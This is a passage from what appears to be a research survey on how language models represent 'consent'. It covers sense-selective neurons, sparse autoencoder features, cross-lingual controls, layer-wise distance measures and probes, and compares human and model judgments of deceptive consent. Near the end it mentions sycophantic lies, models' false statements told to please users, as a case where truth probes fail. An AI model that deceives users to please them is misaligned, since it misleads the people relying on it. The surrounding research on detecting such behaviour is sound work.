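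These directions are the ones that separate words from their synonyms, so removing them was bound to make synonyms more alike. The useful finding is how few had to be removed. The paper says the synonyms became less alike, but that would have widened the gap, so the signs in its table are probably reversed.

The distinction between sense-selective and sense-blind neurons also has some practical value. A word-sense classifier was 89.8 per cent accurate with selective neurons, 88.3 per cent with all neurons and 83.6 per cent with blind ones. The team also used ROME, which edits what a model has learned by changing an MLP's weights, to alter the model's prediction for one sense of a word while leaving the other alone. Edits restricted to sense-selective neurons scored 0.540 for selectivity, compared with 0.519 for ordinary edits and 0.512 for edits to sense-blind neurons. The gain is statistically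 reliable (p = 0.002) but small.

### Why "consent" is a harder case than "bank"

Ait Hou and Hwa deliberately chose words whose senses are far apart. Their pairs of senses averaged 0.16 on a measure of closeness in WordNet's hierarchy, where 1 means identical. The lender and riverside senses of "bank" have so little in common that a neuron that responds alike to both is probably not responding to a shared meaning. But a neuron that responds alike to medical and data-protection consent could be responding to the idea of permission, which both senses share.

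The lexical contribution ratio would get this case wrong. Suppose that two senses of a word share a fraction s of their meaning. A pair that shares the word but not the sense then gains F + sM, and the ratio becomes

R = (F + sM − M) / (F + M)

With the values for LLaMA-2-70B, the ratio R is 0.45 if the senses have nothing in common and 0.67 if s = 0.8. The word with related senses therefore appears to depend more on spelling, although spelling contributes the same amount in both cases. Applying the unchanged ratio to "consent" would count its shared meaning as shared spelling.

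R also measures total overlap across thousands of neurons. A single direction could make up a tiny part of that total and still determine whether the model predicts a complaint after an unwanted kiss. So a high ratio for "consent" would be compatible with the single-variable view.

### A control for the word itself

The missing experiment needs texts in which the word and the meaning come apart. For surgery, these four would do:

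| | She consents | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| With the word | "She gave the surgeon her consent." | "She refused the surgeon her consent." |
| Without the word | "She told the surgeon to go ahead." | "She told the surgeon to stop." |

A spelling feature should be active in the top row, and a feature for the general topic should be active in all four cells. A variable that tracks consent should be high only in the left column. Researchers would have to read the activations at the full stop, because two of the sentences don't contain the word. Repeating the table for sex, leases and cookies would show whether one variable is high only in the left column in every domain.

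The next step is to replace "consent" with "permission", "authorised" and "agreed to". These are imperfect synonyms, since "authorised" sounds official and "agreed to" fits contracts better than "consent" does. A feature that responded to "permission" but not to "agreed to" might be tracking this difference in meaning rather than a spelling. The set should also include words with similar spellings, such as "consensus", to detect features like the one for the root "consens" in Gemma-2-27B.

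Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ran comparable tests on features that seemed to represent reasoning. They inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45 to 90 per cent of the features became noticeably more active. For 248 of the remaining features, another language model wrote text without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of the 248 passed this test. Similar tests for consent would insert " consent" into recipes and rewrite consent forms without the word.

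Ma and colleagues also explain why a sparse autoencoder might prefer a word to a meaning. Suppose an activation contains a fixed cue, such as the token " consent", and a meaning of total strength 1 that varies randomly over n dimensions. Even with an ideal dictionary, a sparsity penalty λ limits the share of the meaning's squared length that the features preserve, on average, to at most

√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√n / 2

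For λ = 0.5, the limit is 48 per cent when n = 16 and 1.4 per cent when n = 100. The penalty falls much more heavily on many small components than on one large one, so the cue remains. On the single-variable view, the shared meaning of consent lies along one direction, so the penalty should spare it too. If careful searches kept finding only spelling features, that would be mild evidence that the meaning is spread over many directions.

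### Consent that nobody names

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether a model's emotion vectors depend on the emotion being named. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with particular emotions and averaged the activations to get a vector for each emotion. They then wrote 12 prompts that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog has died. Each prompt's activation was generally most similar to the vector for the intended emotion.

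They also tested prompts that differed only in a number. In "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", a dangerous dose should suggest fear and a normal one should not, and the vectors' activation changed with the dose. One could test consent in the same way with "The surgeon explained the risks, and she nodded" and a second version in which she shook her head. These texts could test either a direction built from averages or a single feature. The method's success with emotions makes it promising for consent, but does not show what the test would find.

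### "Einwilligung" and "Zustimmung"

Translating the test texts into German would remove the English spelling, and German often uses different words for different kinds of consent. German laws on medical treatment and data protection use "Einwilligung". "Zustimmung" is broader and common in leases, and the German Civil Code defines "Einwilligung" as "Zustimmung" given in advance. For sex, Germans more often use the adjective "einvernehmlich" or borrow the English word "Consent", which the test texts would have to avoid. If one variable were high for all three German words when someone agrees, and low when they refuse, shared spelling could not explain it.

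Some evidence suggests that translation preserves the meaning such a test depends on. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) translated about 50,000 morally labeled English social media posts into Polish. Classifiers' AUC was only 0.01 to 0.02 lower on the translations. Slang and culturally loaded expressions caused problems, however, so someone who knows German law should check the consent texts.

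Serbian separates spelling from meaning even more cleanly, because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) tested Gemma 3 models on 30 sentences in both alphabets, which have no tokens in common. Overlap, the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in at least one, averaged 0.58 for the same sentence in two alphabets and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. It was 0.54 for paraphrases within one alphabet, so changing every token reduced overlap slightly less than changing the wording did.

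A larger study by Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used 300 sentences and added Russian. These are the averages over all layers of Gemma-3-27B:

| What differs between the two texts | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | 0.73 |
| Wording | 0.63 |
| Language | 0.50 |
| Alphabet, wording and language | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning | 0.13 |

The 0.39 shows that many features are shared even when the spelling is completely different. But both studies looked only at the last token of each sentence, and the unrelated sentences they used for comparison were about different topics. English and Russian texts about an operation might share features for hospitals and surgeons even if one patient agreed and the other refused. The baseline for consent should therefore be a translated text about the same operation in which the patient refuses.

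A feature's label doesn't guarantee that the feature works in other languages. Karne found that features whose labels described content missed the same content up to four times as often in Serbian as in English paraphrases. A consent feature from a dashboard could fail the German test because German activates it less reliably, even if it tracks meaning in English.

Features shared between languages are easiest to find in the middle layers. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and measured how evenly each feature was active across the five languages. In their 12-layer models, features were most widely shared in the middle layers and more specific to one language at either end. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders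 Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, found most language-specific features in the middle to late layers, so a middle layer will contain both kinds. Larger models also seem to share more features between languages. Anthropic reports that the proportion of shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku is more than twice that in a smaller model.

One objection is that a model might convert German into English internally. "Einwilligung" could then activate a feature for the English word "consent", and the overlap could still come from the English spelling. Some earlier studies found that models process other languages partly through English. But when Harrasse and colleagues trained a model without any English, shared features still appeared in its middle layers. A similar model, trained only on German and French, would be a good place to look for a consent variable that does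 not depend on the English word.

### Moving a meaning without its spelling

All these comparisons measure when features are active, but they don't establish whether the model uses them. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 features of Gemma 2 appeared in all four searches for features involved in translation. Only one had the expected effect, improving translations when the researchers strengthened it and harming them when they removed it. A feature that passed every spelling control for "consent" would still need the same kind of test.

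Attention heads offer a way to test whether senses overlap because of shared meaning or shared spelling, because some heads copy meanings and others copy tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found both types in four open models. When they disabled the heads that copy meanings, the models got worse at translating words and finding synonyms but could still copy nonsense. When they disabled the heads that copy tokens in Llama-2-7B, the model could no longer copy nonsense, and it paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat. They also took the output of 80 heads that copy meanings from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish into Italian and patched it into a prompt that translated another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child".

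The weights of such heads can also serve as a filter. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025), the filter adds up, over the 80 best meaning heads, the matrices that determine what each head copies:

L = Σ W_O · W_V

The team tested the filtering with analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. The nearest word to the result was correct in 80 per cent of cases after filtering and in 47 per cent with the original activations. One could apply L to the vectors for " consent" in the lease and the cookie banner, and to the vector for " permission" in each. If the two uses of "consent" stayed close together after filtering while "permission" moved away, they would share more than a spelling. If "permission" also moved closer, the shared meaning would probably be permission.

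Patching would then test whether the model uses the output of the meaning heads. One could record that output while a model translates "consent" from a hospital form, patch it into a prompt that translates some other word into German, and repeat this with "consent" from the lease. If the hospital output reliably produced "Einwilligung" and the lease output "Zustimmung", the heads' output would contain information about the specific sense as well as whatever the senses share. If both produced the same mixture of the two words, the result would be harder to interpret, because either word is acceptable German in many leases.

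## How the representation of a word changes from layer to layer

Most of the tests described so far use activations from one layer, and the result can depend on which layer that is. In a model's early layers, the lease and the cookie banner might differ mainly in topic. Some layers later, the model might have a separate variable for each sense. Near the end, it might combine these into a single variable for whether somebody has been wronged, if that is all it needs to predict a complaint. Probing the middle of such a model would give evidence for the family view, while probing near the end would give evidence for the single-variable view. Both findings would be correct for the layer tested, so a claim about how a model represents consent has to specify which layer it describes.

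The layer-by-layer evidence comes from words other than "consent", most of which have meanings that differ more from each other, and from sentences about other moral concepts.

### Senses that separate and then move closer

Kawin Ethayarajh (2019) compared the vectors that ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 produce for the same word in different texts, and found that the vectors became less alike in higher layers. This suggests that the vectors for a word's different senses keep moving apart until the last layer. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) reported a more complicated pattern in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*.

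They used homonyms such as "bank" and what they call concept-drift polysemes, which have an older meaning and a newer one that grew out of it, as with the mouse that a cat chases and the wireless mouse that needs batteries. (One of these words is "cookie", in a kitchen and on a website.) Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the sentences and the researchers edited them. The numbers of sentence pairs varied because each model had its own selection:

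| Model | Layers | Homonym pairs | Polyseme pairs | Pairs used for patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 167 | 93 | 66 + 25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 166 | 94 | 74 + 32 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 156 | 86 | 86 + 36 |

At every layer, the team measured the cosine distance between the two activations at the ambiguous word:

distance = 1 − (h_A · h_B) / (‖h_A‖ · ‖h_B‖)

The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The team also turned each activation directly into next-token scores. This method, known as the logit lens, gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. The difference between two such predictions, P and Q, is their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

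D(P ‖ Q) = Σ Pᵢ · log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical, and it has no upper limit.

These results are for homonyms. The GPT-2 figures are means and the others are medians. In Llama and Qwen, some divergences in the last layers were too large to compute, so the team ranked them on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
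|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small: distance | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| GPT-2 small: divergence | 2.08 | 10.70 | 16.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B: distance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B: divergence (rank) | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B: distance | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B: divergence (rank) | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

In all three models, the two vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together, while the predictions kept diverging. The polysemes followed the same pattern. In GPT-2, for example, their distance rose from 0.064 to 0.188 and then fell to 0.153.

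Scott and colleagues overstate their result when they write that the predictions differ most where the distance is smallest. In GPT-2 and Qwen, the late layers still separate the two uses more than the early layers do, and in Qwen the distance rises again in the last layer. Scott and colleagues also set the boundaries between early, middle and late layers after a first look at the results, which makes a peak in the middle group less surprising.

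The team kept only pairs for which the model's next-token predictions already diverged by more than 0.5 (1.0 for patching). The study therefore can't show how often a model fails to distinguish two senses, though this selection doesn't explain why the average in GPT-2 rises to 16. Our four example sentences might well fail this test, because they all end with "consent" and a model would probably predict a full stop after each of them, whatever the sense.

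### How closer vectors can give different predictions

Two vectors can become more alike by cosine distance while the predictions made from them become less alike, because cosine distance treats all directions equally, whereas the model's output depends much more on some directions than on others.

Suppose activations have three dimensions and length 1, since models rescale the final vector before they compute the next-token scores. Suppose also that only the tokens "form" and "banner" can follow " consent". The score for "form" is ten times the third number of the activation, and the score for "banner" is the negative of that.

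| | Hospital text | Website text | Distance | Probability of "form" | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.72 | 50% in both | 0 |
| Late layer | (0.96, 0, 0.28) | (0.96, 0, −0.28) | 0.16 | 99.6% and 0.4% | 5.6 |

In the middle layer, the two senses differ greatly along the second dimension, but this difference has no direct effect on the prediction. The later layers convert it into a smaller difference along the third dimension, which determines the prediction almost completely.

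GPT-2 fits this explanation well. Scott and colleagues also measured the cosine distance between the next-token scores, and for GPT-2's polysemes it rose throughout, from 0.101 to 0.290 to 0.410. In Llama and Qwen, however, the scores also moved closer together in the late layers, with the distance falling from 0.65 to 0.55 in Llama and from 0.71 to 0.61 in Qwen. For these two models, the explanation must involve the last step, which turns scores into probabilities. This step raises e to the power of each score, so it magnifies differences among the few most likely tokens, whereas cosine distance also counts the scores of many thousands of tokens that the model would hardly ever choose.

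### Patching, ablation and the word-order control

To test whether the late vectors still affect the model's predictions, Scott and colleagues took the activation at the ambiguous word in one sentence and patched it into the other at the same layer. They counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence the activation came from. For homonyms, the overlap was 23 to 34 per cent with patches in early layers, 66 to 79 per cent in middle layers and 95 to 97 per cent in late layers. For polysemes, it was 24 to 41, 56 to 78 and 93 to 97 per cent.

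The early figures may reflect no effect, because the team accepted pairs whose predictions already overlapped by up to 40 per cent. The late figures are close to what the method would be expected to produce. If the predictions are for the token right after the ambiguous word, as such high overlaps imply, a patch in the last layer replaces everything the model uses to make them. The middle layers provide the best evidence, because the many layers after them could have restored the original prediction from the surrounding words but mostly didn't.

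But this does not show that the word's meaning caused the change. One pair contrasts "The big brown bear catches salmon well" with "She could not bear the heavy weight". A noun and a verb need different words after them, so patching one "bear" into the other would change the prediction even if the vector contained only grammar. "Consent" can also be a noun or a verb, so a patch from "I consent to" into "my consent" would have the same problem.

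The team also set the activations of one layer to zero and measured how much the distance and the divergence fell in later layers. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing an early layer removed practically all of the distance, while zeroing a late layer removed only about 10 per cent in GPT-2 and 5 per cent in Qwen. In Llama, the distance never fell by more than about 14 per cent, but the divergence fell by 95 to 100 per cent whichever layer was zeroed. Scott and colleagues could not explain why Llama differed. This experiment provides little evidence about word senses in particular, because zeroing a layer removes everything in it, including grammar and topic. The divergence would also be zero in a model so damaged that it predicted the same token after every text.

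A final experiment, on Llama only, tested whether a change of word order could produce such distances by itself. It compared "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", along with other reordered sentences:

| Llama-3.2-3B | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homonyms | 0.483 | 0.546 | 0.482 |
| Reordered sentences | 0.113 | 0.223 | 0.190 |
| Difference between the two | 0.370 | 0.323 | 0.292 |

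The homonyms were much further apart at every layer, so word order doesn't explain the distances. But the reordered sentences have the same rise and fall, although "cat" means the same thing in both. The peak in the middle layers may therefore be a general property of Llama's activations that has nothing to do with ambiguity. If we subtract the control, the separation is largest in the early layers and shrinks from there. (Subtracting one median from another is only a rough correction.)

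The control also leaves out a more important comparison, between sentences that use "bank" in the same sense but in different contexts. Reordered sentences contain nearly the same words, while the sentences about river banks and savings banks have different topics. Some of the distance between the two uses of "bank" could therefore come from the topic alone, and measuring how much would require this comparison.

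### The best layer depends on the model

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, made this comparison in 21 models. They had language models write ten sentences for each of two meanings of a homonym, and linguists checked the results. They then calculated a disambiguation score:

D-score = (S_same − B_same) − (S_cross − B_cross)

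S_same is the average similarity between uses of the word with the same meaning, and S_cross is the average between uses with different meanings. Both are measured in degrees, as 90 minus the angle between the vectors. Each B is the corresponding similarity between randomly chosen words from the same sentences. Ethayarajh introduced this kind of correction because the vectors in many models lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have similar vectors. Here the correction should also remove part of the effect of topic, since the other words in a sentence about rivers share its topic.

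| Model | Text it can use | Best layer for English | D-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Both sides | 7 of 12 | 18.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | Both sides | 11 of 12 | 11.4 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | Both sides | 12 of 24 | 25.3 |
| GPT-2 small | Earlier text only | 9 of 12 | 9.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | Earlier text only | 48 of 48 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Earlier text only | 6 of 28 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Earlier text only | 6 of 32 | 16.9 |
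| Qwen2.5-7B | Earlier text only | 8 of 28 | 14.0 |

The best layer is about a fifth of the way through Llama and at the very end of GPT-2 XL. For Llama-3.2-3B, which both teams tested, the result fits the corrected figures from the word-order control better than it fits the original peak in the middle layers. Correcting for the general shape of the activation space can therefore change which layer looks best.

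The best layer can also depend on the language. For Chinese homonyms, Llama-3.2-3B did best at layer 23, although its D-score there was only 6.7. A layer chosen with English consent forms may therefore work poorly in a test with the German words "Einwilligung" and "Zustimmung".

Ma and colleagues found that the meanings of a homonym were generally easier to separate when they belonged to different parts of speech, as with "fly", than when both were nouns or both were verbs. In English, this advantage was nearly always largest in an earlier layer than the one that separated meanings best overall. A probe in an early layer might separate "I consent to" from "my consent" because of grammar, so test sentences for the four domains should all use the noun or all use the verb.

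Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024), in *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, compared models with people. They wrote 812 pairs of short Spanish sentences around 102 nouns, such as "aceite", which can be olive oil or motor oil. After exclusions, 131 native speakers remained, who had rated how related the two uses were from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.35 for same-sense pairs and 2.11 for different-sense pairs.

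In BETO, a Spanish version of BERT with 12 layers, the distance between the two vectors distinguished same-sense from different-sense pairs best at layer 6. But it predicted the ratings best at layer 12, where it accounted for 36 per cent of their variance, compared with 35 per cent at layer 7. Knowing only whether the sense was the same accounted for 61 per cent, so the distances did not match people's sense boundaries very well at any layer.

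Among the 12 models they tested, the BERT and RoBERTa families improved up to a certain depth and then levelled off, while ALBERT-type models improved and then got worse in the last layers. Rivière and colleagues found similar but weaker differences in English. All their models represented different senses as too similar and uses of the same sense as too different. They suggest that the lookup vector may continue to make the later vectors more alike. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) applied the same method to monolingual and multilingual models and also found none that surpassed the agreement between human raters.

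### Results that seem to conflict

Other studies covered earlier also have results by layer, and they appear to put the important changes in different places. But they measure different things:

| Study and model | What it measures | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Scott and colleagues, GPT-2 small | Distance between two uses of a word | Largest in layers 4–8 |
| Ma and colleagues, GPT-2 small | Distance between meanings, compared with distance within a meaning | Largest at layer 9 |
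| Minegishi and colleagues, GPT-2 small | How often the most active feature changes with the meaning | Rises from about layer 6 |
| Ait Hou and Hwa, GPT-2 small | How much more overlap a shared word produces than a shared meaning | Falls from 0.74 to 0.29 |
| Yu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | How closely features match directions for moral foundations | Peaks at layers 15–19 |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | The same | High in early and late layers |
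| Yu and colleagues, Qwen3-30B | The same | Peaks in the final layers |

The findings in the first four rows are compatible. Two vectors can move closer while the strongest feature changes, as in our example with three dimensions, where the third feature would replace the second as the strongest. The lexical contribution ratio of Ait Hou and Hwa can also fall while the distance between senses shrinks, because the ratio also depends on synonyms and describes MLP neurons, not the residual stream. The ratio stayed above zero at every layer of all the models they tested.

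Some of the rise in specificity that Minegishi and colleagues report from layer 6 onwards could come from worse sparse autoencoders. Their autoencoders reconstructed the activations less accurately in deeper layers, and unstable features raise specificity. To test this, one would need to know whether the strongest feature also changed more often in those layers between sentences that use a word with the same meaning.

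At every fourth layer, Yu and colleagues took the ten features closest to each moral direction and averaged how close they were. A peak in this average could mean that the model represents the concept most clearly at that layer, or only that the layer's dictionary happens to contain well-matched features. The results also don't cover ambiguous words, and the directions come from the last token of a scenario, when the model has processed all of it.

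Still, the results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that the model distinguishes word meanings before it represents moral content. It separates the meanings of English homonyms best at layer 6, while its features match moral directions best around the middle of its 32 layers. It would make sense for a model to distinguish the meanings of "bank" or "consent" before it represents whether anyone has behaved badly. The two measures are too different to establish this order, and Qwen's early and late peaks show that it would not hold for every model.

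### Choosing a layer for consent

There is no standard layer for studying how a model represents the word "consent". A researcher would have to test every layer, choose the best one on one set of texts and report the result on another, because the best of 32 layers will look good partly by luck. A trained probe would work better than cosine distance, since it can detect a small but reliable difference in a late layer. Scott and colleagues did not train probes, so they don't know whether a simple classifier could still identify the word's sense in layers where the vectors move closer together.

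The choice also depends on what the probe is for. One could begin near layer 6, at the word itself, to test whether Llama distinguishes medical consent from data-protection consent. The middle layers, at the end of the sentence, would be a better starting point for testing whether it represents that somebody has consented. The two searches could easily find different numbers of variables.

The distance between a word's senses doesn't show which of the three views is correct at any layer. The representations of medical and sexual consent could be close together in a late layer and still lead to different predictions. A large distance between them in a middle layer could reflect different settings, such as hospitals and bedrooms, rather than different meanings of the word.

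A better measure is the shift between consent and refusal within each domain, because the topic cancels out. One could compute this shift at every layer for surgery, sex, leases and cookies, then check how closely the four shifts align. If they pointed in different directions at layer 6 but in nearly the same direction at layer 20, that would suggest that the model first represents each kind of consent separately and later represents them along a common direction. Patching at both layers would show whether the model uses that direction.

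### When the deciding words come later

In some sentences, a word's vector cannot identify its sense at any layer. GPT-2, Llama and Qwen compute each token's vector from only that token and the text before it, so their vectors for " consent" are identical at every layer in "Her consent to the operation" and "Her consent to the cookies". These models can represent the sense only at a later token, such as "operation" or the full stop.

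This problem affects some of the evidence above. Scott and colleagues kept the sentences "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" for all three models. The distance between the two vectors for "pen" must be zero, and so must the divergence between the next-token predictions. Their own rule should have excluded this pair, unless they checked it at a different token. In "The bank of the river was muddy", only "The" comes before "bank", so the model can't yet tell which meaning is intended. Any distance between this vector for "bank" and the one in "I need to go to the bank" therefore comes from grammar and position, or from clues about only one of the two meanings.

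In Spanish, the word that clarifies a noun's meaning normally follows it. "Informed consent" is "consentimiento informado", so a left-to-right model reaches the noun before the adjective that narrows its meaning. Rivière and colleagues could therefore test only models that use the text on both sides of a word. Such models have an advantage with ambiguous words, but access to later words is not enough by itself. In the study by Ma and colleagues, DeBERTa-v3-large scored much higher than Llama-3.1-8B, which is more than 15 times its size, but RoBERTa-base, which also uses both sides, scored lower than Llama.

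One way around the problem is to give a left-to-right model the same sentence twice and take the activation from the second copy. By then the model has processed "operation", so the vector for the second " consent" can include information from it. This shows what information the model can add to the word's vector when the whole sentence comes before it, but not necessarily what it adds when the sentence appears only once.

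Later words can also change whether there is consent. In "She gave her consent, but an hour later she withdrew it", the vector at "consent" can't include the withdrawal, because a left-to-right model doesn't revise a word's vector after reading later words. A monitor that checked only that token would record that she had consented. To catch the withdrawal, it would also have to check later tokens.

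## Whether what a model learns about one kind of consent carries over to another

A feature that responds to the subject of consent will be active in both "She consented" and "She never consented", so it can't be used to check whether anyone acted properly. A hospital that took the feature as a sign of approval would approve an operation the patient had refused, and using it as a warning instead would flag every properly signed form.

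A model could represent the topic, whether somebody agreed, and whether the agreement was valid. Ideal variables for these would have the following values:

| Text | Topic of consent | Agreement | Valid consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She consented to the scan." | High | High | High |
| "She never consented to the scan." | High | Low | Low |
| "She consented to the scan because he threatened her." | High | High | Low |
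| "The scanner needs a new cable." | Low | Low | Low |

A probe trained on the first and last rows will probably detect the topic, because that is the easiest difference to learn. A probe for valid consent has to be trained on the first three rows. A monitor would still need the topic variable, since a low value for valid consent is alarming in the second row and meaningless in the fourth.

Even a probe for agreement can fail on sentences that contain a negation such as "never". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained to distinguish true from false factual statements without negation. From layer 4 onwards, they did this almost perfectly. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones, and only those from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement. The early probes may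 have detected whether the words of a statement belonged together, regardless of "not". A consent probe from an early layer could similarly give "She did not refuse" a low score for consent.

Features can also respond to a single word. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, examined 91 features of Llama-3.2-1B that distinguished moral prompts, which ended in "is morally", from neutral ones. The features' average activation was 0.150 on the moral prompts and 0.001 on the neutral ones. Changing only the last word to "typically" lowered the average on the moral prompts to 0.007, and changing it to "morally" raised the average on the neutral prompts to 0.096.

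### What people accept as consent

An experiment on valid consent needs examples that are clearly valid or invalid, and people's judgments often differ from legal standards. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers gave Americans short stories in which someone agrees to a proposal because of a deliberate lie. In every story, the liar knows that the other person would refuse if they knew the truth. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far that person had consented:

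| Domain | Subject of the lie | Participants | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Whether the partner is married | 100 | 77 |
| Surgery | Whether insurance will pay | 97 | 67 |
| Police search | What the officers are looking for | 58 | 82 |
| Medical or scientific research | The purpose of the study | 51 | 73 |
| Contract | Termites in a house for sale | 48 | 73 |

Participants disapproved of the lies. They rated the man who hid his marriage 85 out of 100 for wrongness, but most still thought the woman had consented. When Sommers repeated the five stories with a nationally representative sample, the ratings did not differ significantly between domains, as one would expect if people apply one idea of consent everywhere. But only 231 people remained in the analysis, about 46 per story, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. The study also had no story about personal data.

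In another story, a surgeon lies about insurance to persuade a patient to have a bunion operation while she is under anaesthetic for something else. The average consent rating was only 42, compared with 8 when she refused and he operated anyway. When participants had to vote as jurors, 60 per cent called the operation battery when he lied and 69 per cent when she refused, a difference that was not statistically significant. How much deception people tolerate therefore depends on the story and on the question they are asked.

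Threats lowered ratings of consent much more than lies did. When a man got a woman to sleep with him by threatening to spread an embarrassing secret, the average rating was 31, compared with 76 when he lied about being married. An earlier group had judged the two acts about equally wrong, so participants were not simply denying consent whenever someone behaved badly.

Some lies did undermine consent. When a man impersonated his twin brother to sleep with the brother's girlfriend, the average rating was 26. Sommers proposes that a lie undermines consent if it concerns what is essential to the act, even if the deceived person cares more about something else. To test this, 604 people judged a story in which a volunteer at a medical school agrees to an examination because he wants to help students learn. They saw less consent when the professor lied about which part of the body he would examine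 than when he lied about whether the students would learn anything, even though they recognised that the volunteer cared more about the teaching. The same pattern appeared in stories about a tattoo and a purchase.

It is hard to say what is essential to an act without already relying on a view of consent. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (Sommers, 2023) therefore uses two linguistic tests of how people understand actions. The "by" test, which concerns whether someone does one thing by doing another, predicted judgments of consent, but a test of what someone is "basically doing" did not.

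### What language models accept as consent

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, gave the purchase story to eight models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. A customer buys something only to earn reward points for a trip, and plans to give the item to charity. In one version, the clerk lies about what the product is, which is essential to the purchase. In the other, he lies about whether it earns points, which is material to the customer's decision. Each model answered as 202 fictional people with different backgrounds. Every answer came from a separate session that contained only one version, so a model couldn't adjust its answer to fit the other. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 7:

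| | Consent: people | Consent: models | Importance of the lie: people | Importance of the lie: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the product | 3.68 | 2.08 | 5.46 | 5.00 |
| Lie about the points | 4.72 | 2.42 | 6.31 | 6.41 |

Seven of the eight models gave higher consent ratings when the clerk lied about the points, although they rated that lie as more important to the customer. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant difference. The models followed the human pattern, but the difference between their consent ratings was only a third as large, and they rated consent much lower in both versions. Arbel suggests that safety training may have made models cautious about consent, but the experiment didn't test this.

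Sommers published the story and the result in 2020, so the models may have learned both from their training text. Separate sessions do not rule this out, because what a model learned in training can affect its answers in every session.

Arbel also used a story from *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) in which a fee in the small print contradicts what the seller promised. Like laypeople, all eight models gave their highest ratings to whether a court would enforce the fee, lower ratings to whether the customer consented to it, and the lowest to whether it was fair. Models can therefore give different answers about whether somebody agreed and whether the agreement binds them, even within one contract.

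None of this shows how many variables a model has for consent. The purchase story covers only one domain, and even matching answers in all four would not settle the question. A model could produce matching answers by comparing a single consent value with a threshold, or by applying the same learned rule to four separate variables. Different answers would not prove that there are several variables either, because later layers could combine one consent variable with information about the domain. For example, the woman with the festival ticket agreed to both the purchase and marketing, and a model could represent her agreement the same way in both cases but treat only her agreement to marketing as revocable.

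### Probes for truth outside their training domain

Researchers have not published a test of whether a probe for valid consent in one domain works in another. The closest large body of evidence is about truth, which also spans different domains and has a clear opposite.

The most detailed study, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested Llama-3.3-70B on five types of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical conduct. Probes trained on any one type also worked well on the other four. But they were barely better than guessing (AUC about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, which are told to please the user. They did about as badly when the user had asked for false statements, so that telling the truth went against the user's expectations.

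A probe trained on all the domains together worked on all of them, and the paper concludes that a general truth direction exists. But because the training data included every domain, the probe's direction could be a sum of separate directions for different domains. The paper gives this as a possible reason why steering along the general direction did not improve truthfulness. The steering test also used only factual questions, which favoured directions from factual domains.

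A stricter test leaves one domain out of training. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) ran this test on probes that predicted whether a model's own answer was correct, using seven sets of questions that included general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred between the general-knowledge sets but mostly failed between those and biology or arithmetic. Training on six sets did not produce a probe that worked well on the seventh. Training on several sets helped more in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026). A probe trained on one set of questions had an AUC of only 0.39 to 0.66 on others, but training on three sets and testing on a fourth raised the AUC considerably in all five instruction-trained models. For Mistral-7B, it rose by 42 and 33 percentage points on two of the sets.

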